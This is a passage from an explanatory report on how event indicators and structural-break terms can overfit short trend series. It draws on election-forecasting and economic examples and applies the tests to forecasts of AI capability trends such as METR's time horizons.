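These statistics are on the scale of a squared t-statistic, so searching the middle 70% raises the t needed for significance from 1.96 to about 2.95. The manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, which runs the test, cites Andrews's advice to leave out 15% of the observations at each end when there is no better information. A break near the end leaves too few observations after it to estimate what changed. For AI trends, this restriction almost always excludes a step that begins with the newest model, which is often the one people most want to test.

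Applied to a step in the eight-point series, with at least two scores on each side, the search gives:

| Step begins at | Estimated step | F statistic |
|---|---|---|
| t = 3 | +1.1 | 0.2 |
| t = 4 | +3.5 | 1.8 |
| t = 5 | −4.3 | 2.7 |
| t = 6 | −3.9 | 2.4 |
| t = 7 | +1.1 | 0.2 |

The largest F statistic, 2.7, is below even the ordinary threshold of 6.6 for a single date with five degrees of freedom. The estimates also change sign depending on the date chosen. From the same eight scores, an analyst who believed there was a breakthrough at t = 4 would report a jump of 3.5 points, and one who believed there was a setback at t = 5 would report a drop of 4.3.

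Even Andrews's critical values are probably too low for most AI trend lines. They assume a large sample and, as Hansen (2012) notes in *Structural Breaks*, regressors whose distribution stays the same over time, which rules out a steadily rising release date. Christiano's GNP example gives some idea of the possible error. For two coefficients and a search over the middle 90% of the series, Andrews's table implies an F threshold of about 6.4, whereas Christiano's simulations gave 10.2, although that search also extended closer to the ends. With a dozen models, it is safer to simulate many series from the unbroken line, as Christiano did, run the same search on each, and count how often the largest statistic is at least as large as the real one.

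### Choices that no formula counts

All these corrections need a list of the alternatives, and an analyst chooses more than the date or the data point. An analyst of AI progress might have five candidate events in mind and could represent each as an impulse, a step or a slope change. The score could be on its original scale or a logarithmic one. The series could include all models, only record-setters or only one laboratory's models, and it could start at any of three dates. That makes 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 270 possible regressions. The analyst may run just one and feel that they did no search, but they have already ruled out most of the others by looking at the plot.

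*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) measured the effect of such a search on data with no real pattern. Each simulation generated 2,520 returns of pure noise, tried K unrelated trading rules on them, and kept the rule with the largest absolute test statistic. It then scored that rule on fresh noise.

| Rules tried (K) | Average winning statistic | Same rule on fresh data | Winner passes the 5% test |
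|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

On fresh data, the best-scoring rule did no better than a rule picked at random, however many rules were tried. In the data used for the search, its statistic grew roughly as √(2 ln 2K), where K is the number of rules tried. This growth is slow, so a somewhat stricter threshold protects against a small search. But the false positive rate rises fastest over the first few tries, from about 5% with one rule to 40% with ten.

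The 270 regressions would not count as 270 separate tries, because many of them are nearly the same. Moving the start date by a month barely changes the fitted line. Nikolopoulos estimates an effective number of tries,

K_eff = K² / Σ ρᵢⱼ²

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the test statistics of specifications i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs, including each specification with itself. If all are unrelated, K_eff equals K, and if all are identical, it equals 1. In one simulation, 500 rules that fell into ten groups of near-copies had an average winning statistic of 1.90, exactly as ten unrelated rules did. If the 270 trend regressions also amounted to about ten independent tries, an analyst who reported the best one would find a "significant" event in noise about 40% of the time.

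K_eff is hard to estimate for a published trend line because the calculation needs the full set of specifications the analyst might have used, and readers usually see only one. Nikolopoulos makes the same complaint about corrections in finance that require the true value of K. Scoring the forecast on later data avoids the need to count specifications, provided the analyst made every choice before those data arrived.

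Searching over specifications also exaggerates real effects. The specification with the largest statistic tends to be one where the noise runs in the same direction as the effect, so its estimate is too large on average. This matters most for steps and slope changes, whose coefficients carry over into the forecast.

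## When have event indicators helped or hurt forecasts outside AI?

Outside AI, event indicators have helped analysts measure relationships in data with a few extreme observations, but terms added to correct a past forecasting error have done little to improve the next forecast. Forecasting US presidential elections is the closest parallel to extrapolating AI trends, because forecasters fit regressions to about 20 elections and publish their predictions before the vote.

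### Fair's war term

The Yale economist Ray Fair has used the state of the economy to predict presidential elections since 1980. In *Econometrics and Presidential Elections*, Fair (1996) models the Democratic share of the two-party vote using growth in the election year, inflation over the 15 quarters before the election, and the number of those quarters with strong growth, which he calls good news. Other variables record which party holds the White House, how long it has held it, and whether the president is running again.

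The equation also has an indicator that is 1 for 1920, 1944 and 1948 and 0 for every other election. Fair reasoned that voters may not have reacted to inflation and good news in the usual way in those elections, because the world wars dominated the 15 quarters before them. He set both effects to zero for the three elections and used the indicator to account for the average difference. Because the three elections share one coefficient, they still help to estimate the effect of election-year growth, which they wouldn't if each had its own impulse indicator. PollyVote's *Fair's presidential vote equation* gives the coefficient in a recent version as 3.25 points. A Democrat was president in all three years, so the data can't show whether a world war helps the party in power or just helped the Democrats.

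Fair added the war term in an update meant mainly to explain a large miss. The previous version had predicted an easy win for George H. W. Bush in 1992 and was wrong by 9.8 points, more than three times its standard error. Fair then tried several definitions of growth and inflation, different thresholds for a good quarter, and five versions of the variable for time in office. The new equation had eight coefficients fitted to the 20 elections from 1916 to 1992. Its standard error was 1.9 points, and its largest miss was 3.4 points.

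Fair acknowledged that some of his choices, including the treatment of the war years, had helped the fit, and that the equation might be "better at explaining the past than the future". The good-news variable was significant even in a regression that stopped in 1960, which suggested to him that it was "not merely a dummy variable for the 1992 election". The equation fitted through 1960 also predicted the seven elections from 1964 to 1988 with an average error of 1.4 points. This second check is weaker than it looks, because Fair had chosen the variables after seeing all seven results. The same equation missed the 1992 result by 7.2 points.

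The next election was a fairer test of the updated equation. In May 1996 it gave Bill Clinton 49.5%, and he won almost 55%. The four older versions, which had none of the changes, all predicted a substantial Clinton victory. Part of the error may come from the economic forecasts that Fair had to use as inputs, but the update improved the fit to 1992 and not the forecast for 1996.

Fair has kept the form of the equation since then, apart from raising the threshold for a good quarter from 2.9% to 3.2% growth. After the 2024 election, Fair's *Vote Equations* put the standard error at about 3 points. The increase gives a rough idea of how optimistic the original 1.9 was. With eight coefficients, 20 elections and a standard error of 1.9, the squared residuals add up to 12 × 1.9², or 43. With the 27 elections from 1916 to 2020 and a standard error of 3, they add up to 19 × 3², or 171. The seven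 new elections therefore added about 18 each, which means a typical miss of around 4 points. This ignores revisions to the economic data, but it suggests that the equation's typical error on new elections has been about twice what its fit implied in 1992.

### Abramowitz's polarization term

Alan Abramowitz, a political scientist at Emory University, predicts the vote share of the president's party with a model called "Time for Change". In its basic form, which Abramowitz (2012) fitted to the 16 elections since the Second World War, the share is

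47.3 + 0.107 × (net approval) + 0.541 × (growth) + 4.4 × (first-term incumbent)

Net approval is the president's approval minus disapproval in June, growth is the annualised rate for the second quarter, and the last variable is 1 if a first-term president is running. The model had correctly predicted the popular-vote winner in the last five elections, with an average error of about 2 points. But it had overestimated the winner's share in the last four. In 1996, for instance, it predicted almost 57% for Clinton, who received less than 55%.

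Abramowitz's explanation was polarization. If fewer voters are willing to cross party lines, a popular president or a strong economy gains the incumbent party less than it used to. He added a variable for this and got

46.9 + 0.105 × (net approval) + 0.635 × (growth) + 5.22 × (first-term incumbent) − 2.76 × (polarization)

The polarization variable is 0 before 1996. From 1996 on, it is +1 if a first-term president is running or the president's net approval is positive, and −1 if no first-term president is running and net approval is negative. It therefore takes 2.76 points from whichever side the basic model favours because of incumbency or approval, and in all four elections the model had overestimated that side. The revised model matched the 1996 and 2004 results to within 0.2 points. This close fit is limited evidence for the variable, because Abramowitz chose its start date and signs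 after seeing the four misses, and only those four elections directly inform its coefficient.

A critic writing in *The 2012 Election* (2012) asked whether the term was "simply an ad hoc retrofit". The critic argued that American voters had sorted themselves more neatly into the two parties and the candidates had moved apart, but voters had not become more extreme. Abramowitz could point to surveys in which a growing share of Americans saw a strong difference between the parties and cared who won, but the critic thought sorting explained those answers equally well. The critic conceded that the term might work even if the explanation was wrong, but wanted evidence that voters' perceptions had shifted specifically in 1996 and that the shift had lasted. That request is reasonable because the start date is the part of the term that Abramowitz based on the forecast misses.

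For 2012, with Barack Obama's net approval at +2 and the first estimate of second-quarter growth at 1.5%, the basic model gives 52.7% and the revised model, which includes the term, gives 50.5%. Abramowitz's final forecast was 50.6%, according to *Election Forecast* (2013). Obama won 52.0% on the final count, so the revised model missed by 1.4 points and the basic one would have missed by 0.7. Brookings still rated the published forecast the most accurate in its set of models that year. The term made the forecast slightly worse in its first real test, but typical errors are about 2 points, so a single election can't establish which version is better.

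### Later elections

Significance (2016) reported that both models had Donald Trump winning the popular vote in 2016, but Hillary Clinton won it with 51.1% of the two-party vote. It is unclear whether the polarization term contributed to the error. The magazine lists it among the inputs to Abramowitz's model, but in *Will Time for Change Mean Time for Trump?* Abramowitz describes a model with three predictors and doesn't mention a polarization term. He had disowned the model's forecast before the vote because the model assumes that both parties nominate mainstream candidates. He could not have fixed it by adding an indicator for an unusual candidate, because there were no earlier elections of that kind from which to estimate the coefficient.

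The pandemic made the economic data misleading in 2020. A model that the consulting firm Oxford Economics had built on Fair's work predicted in February that Trump would get 55% of the vote. Three months later, with some 40 million Americans newly unemployed, it predicted 35%, according to Fortune (2020). He received about 47.8%. An indicator for a past election would not have helped, because the 2020 growth figure was far outside the range of the data used to fit the model.

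Significance later reported that Fair declined to make a forecast, saying that his model "has nothing to say about the effects of pandemics". Abramowitz took the economy out of his model because he expected many voters not to hold Trump responsible for the downturn. He wrote in Sabato's Crystal Ball (2020) that his electoral-vote forecast was off by only 13. Both men made these decisions before the election, so the result could have counted against them, whereas a term added afterwards to explain 2020 would not have faced that test.

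| Election | Model | Forecast for the Democrat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Vote equation, about 100 days before | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| 2012 | Time for Change with polarization term | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| 2012 | Time for Change without it | 52.7% | 52.0% |
| 2016 | Both models | Below 50% | 51.1% |
| 2020 | Oxford Economics, three months after February | 65% | 52.2% |
| 2024 | Vote equation | 49.5% | 49.3% |

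The 2024 forecast was partly lucky. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, a forecast falls within 0.2 points of the result only about one time in twenty. The war term did not directly affect this forecast, or any other Fair has published, because its value has been 0 in every election since 1948.

### Pandemic months in economic forecasting

Lenza and Primiceri found that economists could drop the extreme months of 2020 when estimating coefficients but not when forecasting. Decades of ordinary months are enough to estimate, for example, how consumption usually responds to unemployment. But leaving the extreme months out of a forecast made in June 2020 would have meant assuming that the economy had returned to normal overnight.

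Lenza and Primiceri instead kept the months and estimated how much noisier they were. Each month gets a scale factor s, which multiplies the typical size of every shock in that month. It equals 1 before March 2020 and takes a separate value in each of March, April and May. After that it shrinks back towards 1:

s(j months after May) = 1 + (s(May) − 1) × ρʲ

The model estimates ρ, a number between 0 and 1, along with everything else.

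The estimation weights each month's squared residuals by 1/s², where s is that month's factor. April's factor was about 70, so April counted for about 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month, which is nearly the same as deleting it. Unlike deletion, however, this method also widens the forecast ranges, because the factor stays high in later months. May's factor was about 20, and if ρ were 0.8, the factor would still be 16 in June and 6 in November. An impulse indicator is equivalent to an infinite factor for one month and a factor of 1 for the next.

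An analyst of AI progress can't simply copy this method. Lenza and Primiceri had several economic series that shared the same factor, so even a single month gave them several pieces of evidence about the factor's size. One outlying model on one trend line gives the analyst a single residual, which is very little evidence of how noisy the next release will be. The analyst would need other evidence, such as how often earlier models had missed the trend.

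### When is an event term justified?

George Box and George Tiao described the classic case in *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975). In intervention analysis, the analyst starts with a known event and an expectation about its effect, then checks whether the series changed as expected. One of their examples was ozone in downtown Los Angeles from 1955 to 1972. In 1960, a new freeway diverted traffic, and a local rule cut the reactive hydrocarbons in petrol. From 1966, new cars needed modified engines.

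Box and Tiao used a step for the 1960 changes. For the engine rule, they used a term that grew every year as new cars replaced old ones. It had separate rates for summer and winter because sunlight drives ozone formation. They estimated a drop of about 1.1 parts per hundred million in 1960 and a further summer drop of about 0.25 a year from 1966. The winter effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

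Their method also allows an effect to build up gradually. If x is the indicator, the effect at time t can follow

effect(t) = δ × effect(t − 1) + ω × x(t)

With ω = 2, δ = 0.5 and a step indicator, the effect is 2 in the first period, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches ω/(1 − δ) = 4. Estimating δ takes a fair number of observations after the event, and the newest part of an AI series doesn't have them.

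The ozone terms are convincing because the evidence for them came from outside the ozone data. Public records gave the dates, and knowledge of cars and chemistry suggested the shapes of the effects. Perron's 1929 and 1973 breaks also had dates known from outside the data, but economists chose those two events partly because they stood out in the data.

A documented change in measurement is an even better reason to add a term. For example, METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and a step for the new version would keep the resulting shift in time horizons out of the estimated rate of progress. The analyst could measure the step by comparing models that METR scored under both versions, instead of inferring it from a bend in the trend.

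These reasons justify using an event term to describe the past. To forecast with it, the analyst also needs to know its future value and whether its effect will last. The Los Angeles petrol rule remained in force, so its step indicator could reasonably stay at 1. But with Box and Tiao's other main example, the US price controls of 1971, a forecaster would have needed to know when the government would lift the controls.

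Knowing an indicator's future value isn't enough either. Abramowitz's coding rule fixed the polarization variable at +1 for 2012, but the variable's start date was chosen based on the model's own errors. A pandemic indicator had the opposite problem. Its start date was clear, but in mid-2020 nobody knew how long the disruption would last.

### Indicator saturation

Analysts often suspect that a series contains outliers without having a dated event to explain them. Indicator saturation searches for them by a fixed procedure, which at least makes the extent of the search explicit. Santos, Hendry and Johansen set out the impulse version in 2008. In its simplest form it works like this:

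1. Create an impulse indicator for every one of the n observations. They can't all enter one regression together, because there would be more coefficients than data.
2. Split the indicators into two blocks. Run the regression with the first block and note which indicators are significant at a strict level α.
3. Do the same with the second block alone.
4. Put all the noted indicators into one regression and keep those that are still significant at α.

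If the series has no outliers and the errors are normally distributed, the procedure keeps each indicator with a probability of about α. It therefore keeps about α × n indicators by chance, or about one in a series of 100 observations when α is 1%.

Friedrich, Fries and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices*, applied the method to the price of carbon permits in the European Union. They had 538 weekly price changes and set α at 0.005, so about 2.7 indicators should have survived by chance. Ten survived, and seven remained once the regression included coal, gas and oil prices and temperature. The figure of 2.7 is probably too low for this market, because permit prices have calm and turbulent periods and a turbulent week can easily look like an outlier.

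Removing the seven weeks barely changed the estimated effects of fuel prices, although it narrowed their confidence intervals between late 2012 and early 2014. The procedure also kept no indicator after December 2016, even though the most important event in the data came later. The EU adopted a major reform in March 2018, and the price rose from around €10 to €25 a tonne by the end of that year. The rise consisted of many moderate weekly gains, none extreme enough on its own for the procedure to keep an indicator for it. Impulse indicators can easily miss a lasting change in the rate of growth, which is what AI forecasters most want to detect.

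A short series causes more serious trouble. Suppose the eight scores from the earlier worked example (2, 3, 3, 9, 6, 4, 8 and 9) are split into two blocks, the first four dates and the last four. No indicator has a t-statistic above 2.0 in size, and the 5% threshold with two degrees of freedom is 4.3, so the procedure keeps none. If dates 3 to 6 form one block and the other four dates form the second, the regression with indicators for dates 3 to 6 fits the other four scores exactly. The procedure then keeps the indicators for t = 3, 4 and 6, however strict the threshold, and the final regression has an R² of 1 and a prediction interval of zero width. Software usually tries many different blocks, which makes the result less arbitrary in long series, but a series of eight still has too little data.

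### The Bayesian version

Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026), in *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*, replace the yes-or-no threshold with probabilities. Their method is for panels, such as emissions from many countries over many years, and includes a possible step at almost every date in every country. Each possible step has a prior probability of being real, for example 50%, and otherwise its size is exactly zero. The prior for a real step treats very small sizes as unlikely but allows very large ones. In one setting, a real step has less than a 5% prior chance of being smaller than the typical size of the noise.

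The method estimates the probability of each step given the data, and an analyst can keep the steps above 50%. This is more informative than a list of selected steps because it distinguishes a step at 55% from one at 99%. The prior also makes false steps easier to reject, because the evidence for a step that doesn't exist fades almost exponentially as the number of periods, T, grows. With a conventional prior, it fades only in proportion to 1/√T. The method handles single outliers separately, so it is less likely to mistake one odd year for a lasting change. In simulations, it did about as well as existing methods when breaks were rare and better when they were numerous or close together.

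Konrad and colleagues show that the method can place a break within a window but can't reliably find its exact date, because steps that begin in neighbouring periods are almost identical variables. The 50% prior would also be generous for a single short series. With 12 observations there are nine admissible dates, so the analyst would expect four or five breaks before looking at any data.

Studies of climate policy also use saturation, but they reverse Box and Tiao's order by finding the breaks first and then looking for policies that could have caused them. Konrad and colleagues applied their method to European road transport emissions and found reductions, beyond those in an earlier study, that they linked to policy. Such links are more persuasive when few policies were introduced around the date of the break. AI has so many releases and new training methods that an analyst could find a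 plausible cause for a break in almost any month.

### What saturation can do for a forecast

Indicator saturation has a known false-alarm rate, under its assumptions, and keeps a few outliers from distorting the coefficients. If it detects a recent step, the forecast can start from the new level, but the method doesn't predict whether the step will last or when the next one will come. Impulse indicators still make the prediction interval too narrow if outliers can recur, even when an objective procedure chose them.

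A forecaster who mainly wants to adapt to a new level may not need indicators. Exponential smoothing, which gives the most weight to the latest observations, moves to the new level within a few periods, whatever the cause of the change. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe it and other simple methods as robust and less prone to overfitting than more complex ones. But smoothing also follows a one-off outlier for a while, especially when it is the newest observation.

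## Which tests reveal that an indicator is overfitting?

The most informative tests compare a trend's predictions with observations left out of the fit, setting every event indicator to the value a forecaster would have given it at the time. Measures that only penalise extra terms are much weaker in short series. A reader with a published table of scores and dates can run nearly all of these tests in a spreadsheet.

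### Count the observations behind each term

The first check is to count the observations, the coefficients, and the observations supporting each term. An impulse indicator always has one supporting observation. A step indicator has as many as fall on the side of its date with fewer observations, and a group indicator has as many as the smaller group. A separate line after a breakpoint has two coefficients, so it fits any two later observations exactly and can't be tested until there is a third.

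The regression with indicators at t = 4 and t = 6 has eight observations and four coefficients, and each indicator applies to only one observation. No test on that series can check either indicator's coefficient, because the indicator would fit its observation exactly whatever the score had been. A step that begins with the newest model has the same problem, since it also applies to only one observation.

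These counts miss terms the analyst tried and discarded. Dalicandro and colleagues, following Babyak, call this problem "phantom degrees of freedom" because each variable an analyst screens uses up a degree of freedom, even if the final model leaves it out. They found such screening in 61 of their 286 regressions. They also cite the statistician Frank Harrell's warning that if every variable in a table is significant, someone has usually filtered out the nonsignificant ones.

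### Penalised measures of fit

Adjusted R² and two information criteria, BIC and AICc, all reward a close fit and charge for each coefficient. A higher adjusted R² is better, while a lower BIC or AICc is better. For a regression with p coefficients and normally distributed errors, leaving out constants,

BIC = n ln(SSR/n) + p ln n

AICc = n ln(SSR/n) + 2k + (2k² + 2k)/(n − k − 1)

SSR is the sum of squared residuals, and k = p + 1 because AICc also counts the noise variance as an estimated quantity. The last term corrects an older criterion, AIC, for small samples. *Corrected Akaike information criterion* (Soch, 2022) gives the term in this form.

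| Measure | Plain line | Two indicators | Chance of favouring two indicators in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted R² | 0.49 | 0.98 | 44% |
| BIC | 13.4 | −10.2 | 35% |
| AICc | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.1% |

The last column assumes that the true trend is a straight line and that the analyst fixed the two dates in advance. Under these assumptions, the indicators have probability r² of leaving less than a share r of the squared residuals. They lower BIC if they leave less than 59%, which happens by chance in 35% of series. They lower AICc only if they leave less than 3.0%. In the example they leave 3.1%, so the models with and without indicators nearly tie on AICc.

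Adjusted R² penalizes extra coefficients too little. Carnegie Mellon University's *Model Selection* (2015), a set of lecture notes, shows that the average squared residual understates the squared error on new data by about 2σ²p/n, where σ² is the noise variance, p is the number of coefficients and n is the number of observations. Adjusted R² corrects for only about half of that. BIC is much stricter than AIC only in large samples. With eight observations, its penalty per coefficient is ln 8 = 2.08, barely more than AIC's penalty of 2.

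AICc differs because its correction grows steeply as k approaches n. Here, adding the indicators raises the correction from 6 to 30. AICc is also sensitive to how parameters are counted. An analyst who forgets to count the noise variance gets an AICc of 15.6 without the indicators and 2.8 with them, which clearly favors the indicators.

None of the three formulas accounts for the search for the events. The example has 28 possible pairs of dates, and the best of them will nearly always satisfy BIC. AICc is so strict at n = 8 that searching all 28 pairs produces a false positive at most about 2.5% of the time, but this protection fades quickly as n grows. With 20 observations, AICc would select a pair fixed in advance in about 7% of noise series, and there would be 190 pairs to search.

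AICc can fail completely even at n = 8. If the analyst also gives t = 3 an indicator, the five scores without indicators lie exactly on the line y = t + 1. SSR is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so no finite penalty can offset it. An exact fit is more likely here than in real data because the scores are whole numbers, but five almost perfectly aligned points would have a similar effect.

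The Carnegie Mellon notes also include a simulation that uses each measure to select among polynomials of degree 1 to 10. The code draws 20 observations from a straight line, although the text describes a quadratic. Selecting by R² always gave degree 10, while adjusted R² gave degree 6 in the median run and BIC gave degree 1. This is a fairer test of BIC than one using post hoc indicators, because the ten candidates were fixed before the data were generated. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012), a checklist of 32 principles, advises against choosing a time-series model by its in-sample fit at all.

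### Leave-one-out tests

A leave-one-out test removes one observation, refits the regression to the rest, predicts the removed score, and repeats this for every observation. For ordinary least-squares regressions, the formula e/(1 − h) gives each held-out error without refitting, where e is the observation's residual and h is its leverage in the full regression.

The shortcut fails for an observation with its own indicator. The residual is 0 and the leverage is 1, so the formula gives 0/0. The result is undefined because removing the observation leaves no data to determine the indicator's coefficient.

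Software handles observations with a leverage of 1 inconsistently. Kranz (2024), in *From Replications to Revelations*, re-ran 608 regressions from economics papers and found that 15.6% had at least one such observation. Some standard errors are calculated by dividing by one minus the leverage, which is zero for these observations. One R package then returns "not a number", while Stata appears to calculate a result from rounding errors. One of R's diagnostic plots leaves these observations out and prints a warning, according to R Documentation's *plot.lm*. An analyst who tells the software to skip missing values may not get the warning.

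Jochmans (2018), in *Heteroskedasticity-robust inference in linear regression models with many covariates*, points out that skipping them does not harm the other coefficients. But skipping them leaves the largest errors out of the score.

The right score uses the value that a forecaster would have used. Before the event, nobody would have set the indicator to 1, so the held-out prediction should set it to 0:

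| Regression and scoring rule | Typical held-out error | Leave-one-out R² |
|---|---|---|
| Plain line | 2.1 | 0.38 |
| Two indicators, their observations skipped | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Two indicators, each 0 when its observation is held out | 1.8 | 0.53 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. Leave-one-out R² here is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared held-out errors to the summed squared deviations from the average score. The plain line's held-out error of 2.1 is close to its residual standard deviation of 2.06. The regression with indicators has a held-out error four times its residual standard deviation of 0.44, which is the clearest sign of overfitting in the example.

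On this test, the indicators reduce the typical error from the plain line's 0.53 to 0.38. Without the two outliers pulling on it, the line passes closer to the other six scores. Part of the gain might come from choosing the outliers with all eight scores in view. *Cross-validating model selection* (2026) warns that this makes such tests misleading. The analyst can avoid this by repeating the search each time a score is left out, picking the two worst points from the seven that remain. In this series, that raises the typical error to 1.8. When the fourth score is left out, for instance, the search removes the third and sixth instead, and the new line misses the fourth by 4.0.

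*How much should we trust R2 and adjusted R2* recommends that economists routinely report leave-one-out R². It re-ran 279 regressions from 100 economics papers, and in the median case R² was 40% higher than leave-one-out R² and adjusted R² was 21% higher. The worst case came from a study of political repression in 58 Soviet regions. As terms were added over five regressions, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.58 and adjusted R² from 0.20 to 0.46, while leave-one-out R² ended at 0.00001. The largest leverage was close to 1 in all five regressions, which is a useful warning sign when a paper reports it.

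That paper instead defines leave-one-out R² as the squared correlation between the actual scores and the held-out predictions. This makes little difference in the example (0.39 for the plain line), but it can make weak models look accurate. A model with no predictors forecasts each held-out score as the average of the others. The higher the held-out score, the lower that average, so the correlation is exactly −1 and its square is a perfect 1. The version based on squared errors doesn't have this problem.

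### Expanding-window tests

Leave-one-out tests use later models to predict earlier ones, which no forecaster can do. An expanding-window test keeps to the order of events:

1. Choose a first forecast date that leaves enough earlier observations to fit the trend.
2. Fit the trend to the data available on that date, using the scores as published then.
3. Include an event term only if an analyst at that date could have known of the event.
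4. Forecast the next observation, with each indicator at the value the analyst would have given it, and record the error.
5. Move forward by one observation and repeat until the data run out.
6. Compare the errors with those of a plain line over the same dates.

Forecasters sometimes test a model on held-out data only once, using a single split between fitting and testing. This is risky because an outlier or a level shift in the test period can make a poor model look better than a more appropriate one (Svetunkov, 2025, *Rolling Origin*). Epoch AI and Anthropic have both run repeated held-out tests on their capability trends.

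Mistakes usually happen in the third step. The standard R function for the test takes the values of outside predictors for both the fitting and the test period, according to R Documentation's *Time series cross-validation*. If the analyst supplies an indicator that is already 1 on the day of a surprise, the test uses information from the future. The second step matters too, because METR's 2026 revision changed some models' time horizons by more than half.

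In the eight-point series, suppose the analyst starts after three scores and adds each indicator as soon as its outlier has appeared:

| Date | Actual score | Forecast from plain line | Forecast with indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 4 | 9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| t = 5 | 6 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| t = 6 | 4 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| t = 7 | 8 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| t = 8 | 9 | 8.3 | 8.9 |

In this case, the indicators reduce the average miss from 3.1 to 2.1 by keeping the first surprise from distorting the next few forecasts, though they don't reduce the first surprise itself. If the analyst left out t = 4 and t = 6, the average miss would appear to be only 0.8.

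But the improvement also relies on some hindsight. After seeing 2, 3, 3 and 9, an analyst could just as reasonably have treated the 9 as the start of a higher level. A step indicator would have given a forecast of 9.5 for t = 5, no better than the plain line. The test is fair only if the analyst also chose the rule for deciding between an impulse and a step before making the forecast. The test can't detect whether an analyst picked the rule because it would have worked. With five forecasts, a single lucky one can also decide the comparison.

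### Placebo dates

A placebo test moves the event to every other possible date, refits the regression each time, and compares the results. If many dates with no known event give an effect as large as the one at the actual date, the estimated effect is weak evidence that the event changed the trend.

With an impulse indicator, the absolute t-statistic in the example is 3.4 at t = 4, 1.8 at t = 6, and 0.6 or less at the other six dates, so t = 4 ranks first of eight. If the analyst chose t = 4 for reasons unrelated to the scores, it had a one in eight (12.5%) probability of ranking first by chance. That is the strongest result a placebo test on eight dates can give, and reaching 5% takes at least 20 dates. If the analyst chose t = 4 because its score looked odd, it was bound to rank first, so its rank is not evidence that the event had an effect.

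A step at t = 4 ranks third among the five possible dates, so there is little support for a lasting breakthrough at that date.

Another version moves the event to a different series. *ITSAPERM* (Linden, 2018) describes a Stata program that treats each untreated unit in turn as if it had received the treatment. If those units also show significant effects, the analyst can't attribute the real unit's change to the treatment. For AI, an analyst could check whether one laboratory's training breakthrough coincides with a jump in other laboratories' models. A jump in all of them would suggest a change in the benchmarks or a common cause. It could also mean that rivals copied the method within weeks, so this version works best soon after the event.

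### Refitting and shifting the breakpoint

The simplest robustness check is to refit the trend without the event term while keeping every observation. In the example, removing the two indicators barely moves the forecast for t = 9 but widens its interval from ±1.6 to ±6.4. The comparison shows that the narrower interval depends on the indicators, though it can't show which interval is right.

For a step or slope change, the reader should also move the breakpoint by one observation in each direction. With separate lines before and after the break, the example gives:

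| Break between | Latest slope | R² | Forecast for t = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 4 and t = 5 | 1.3 | 0.74 | 13.9 |
| t = 5 and t = 6 | 2.5 | 0.74 | 19.5 |
| t = 6 and t = 7 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 13.0 |

The first two breaks fit equally well, but one gives a slope nearly twice the other's. The plain line forecasts 12.1 for t = 12, so most of the apparent acceleration comes from starting the last segment at the low score at t = 6.

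The same test works with single observations. The line after the second break is fitted to three scores, and dropping any one of them moves the forecast for t = 9 from 12.0 to between 10.0 and 16.0.

A real break can also fail these checks. If only three models have come out since the change, moving the breakpoint one model later puts a third of the post-change data on the wrong side. A break is more credible if moving the date makes the fit clearly worse but leaves the sign and rough size of the estimate unchanged. Two neighbouring outliers can produce the same pattern, though, so it doesn't prove that the break is real.

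### Registering the term in advance

The strongest check is to publish the indicator and its predicted effect before the next scores arrive, which removes the need to count the alternatives. The Carnegie Mellon notes recommend applying the same principle by choosing a statistical model on one half of the data and testing it on the other. Eight scores would leave only four in each half, so scores from future AI models have to serve as the second half.

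A useful registration fixes everything that the analyst could otherwise adjust later:

- the event, its date, and whether it enters as an impulse, step, slope change or group indicator
- the expected sign and size of its effect, with an interval
- the score, its scale, and the rule for which models count
- the number of new models to wait for, and the plain trend that the forecast has to beat

An impulse indicator's coefficient makes no prediction about later models, so the forecast to register is mainly the interval. Checking new models against that interval can expose an overconfident regression fairly soon. If a quarter of new models miss the line by as much as the fourth and sixth scores did, there is about a 76% chance that at least one of the next five will, and a miss that large would fall outside an interval of ±1.6.

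Telling two trends apart takes longer. For t = 9, separate lines with a break between t = 5 and t = 6 forecast 12.0, while the plain line forecasts 9.5, and the typical residual is about 2. For t = 12, the separate lines forecast 19.5, which is still within the plain line's 95% interval, whose upper limit is 20.0. A registered forecast on this series would need several new scores to show which trend fits better.

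### What ten observations can detect

All these tests have low power in short series, so they often miss real changes. For example, a series might have ten evenly spaced observations, normally distributed noise, and a real step exactly halfway, at a date the analyst knew in advance. If the step is twice the standard deviation of the noise, an ordinary 5% test detects it only about a quarter of the time. The step has to be about four times the standard deviation to be detected 80% of the time.

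A step and a steady trend look alike over ten points. Once the regression includes the trend, only about a quarter of the step indicator's variation is left to estimate the step. Slope changes are also hard to detect. If scores rise by one standard deviation of the noise per model and the rate doubles halfway through, the test detects the change about half the time. Searching for the date of a break raises the threshold and makes detection less likely, especially when the break is near the end of the series.

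Dalicandro and colleagues stress that Babyak's guideline on observations per variable only concerns overfitting, and that an analyst who meets it still has to calculate how many observations are needed to detect a given effect.

A test that finds no break in ten models is weak evidence that there was none. A confidence interval is more informative than knowing only whether the result is significant. For a step at t = 6 in the eight-point series, the estimate is −3.9, with a 95% interval from −10.4 to +2.6. The result isn't significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a moderate jump to a drop larger than the whole range of the scores.

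## Did AI progress speed up in 2024, or does the extra term only fit better?

AI progress in programming and mathematics very probably sped up around 2024. Analysts found the change in two measures built in different ways, and forecasts that allow for it have since done better than a single straight line. The timing and cause are less clear. The pace seems to have picked up several months before reasoning models arrived in September 2024, although their arrival is the usual explanation.

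### A suspicion from six models

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but added that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". It estimated the faster pace at one doubling about every four months.

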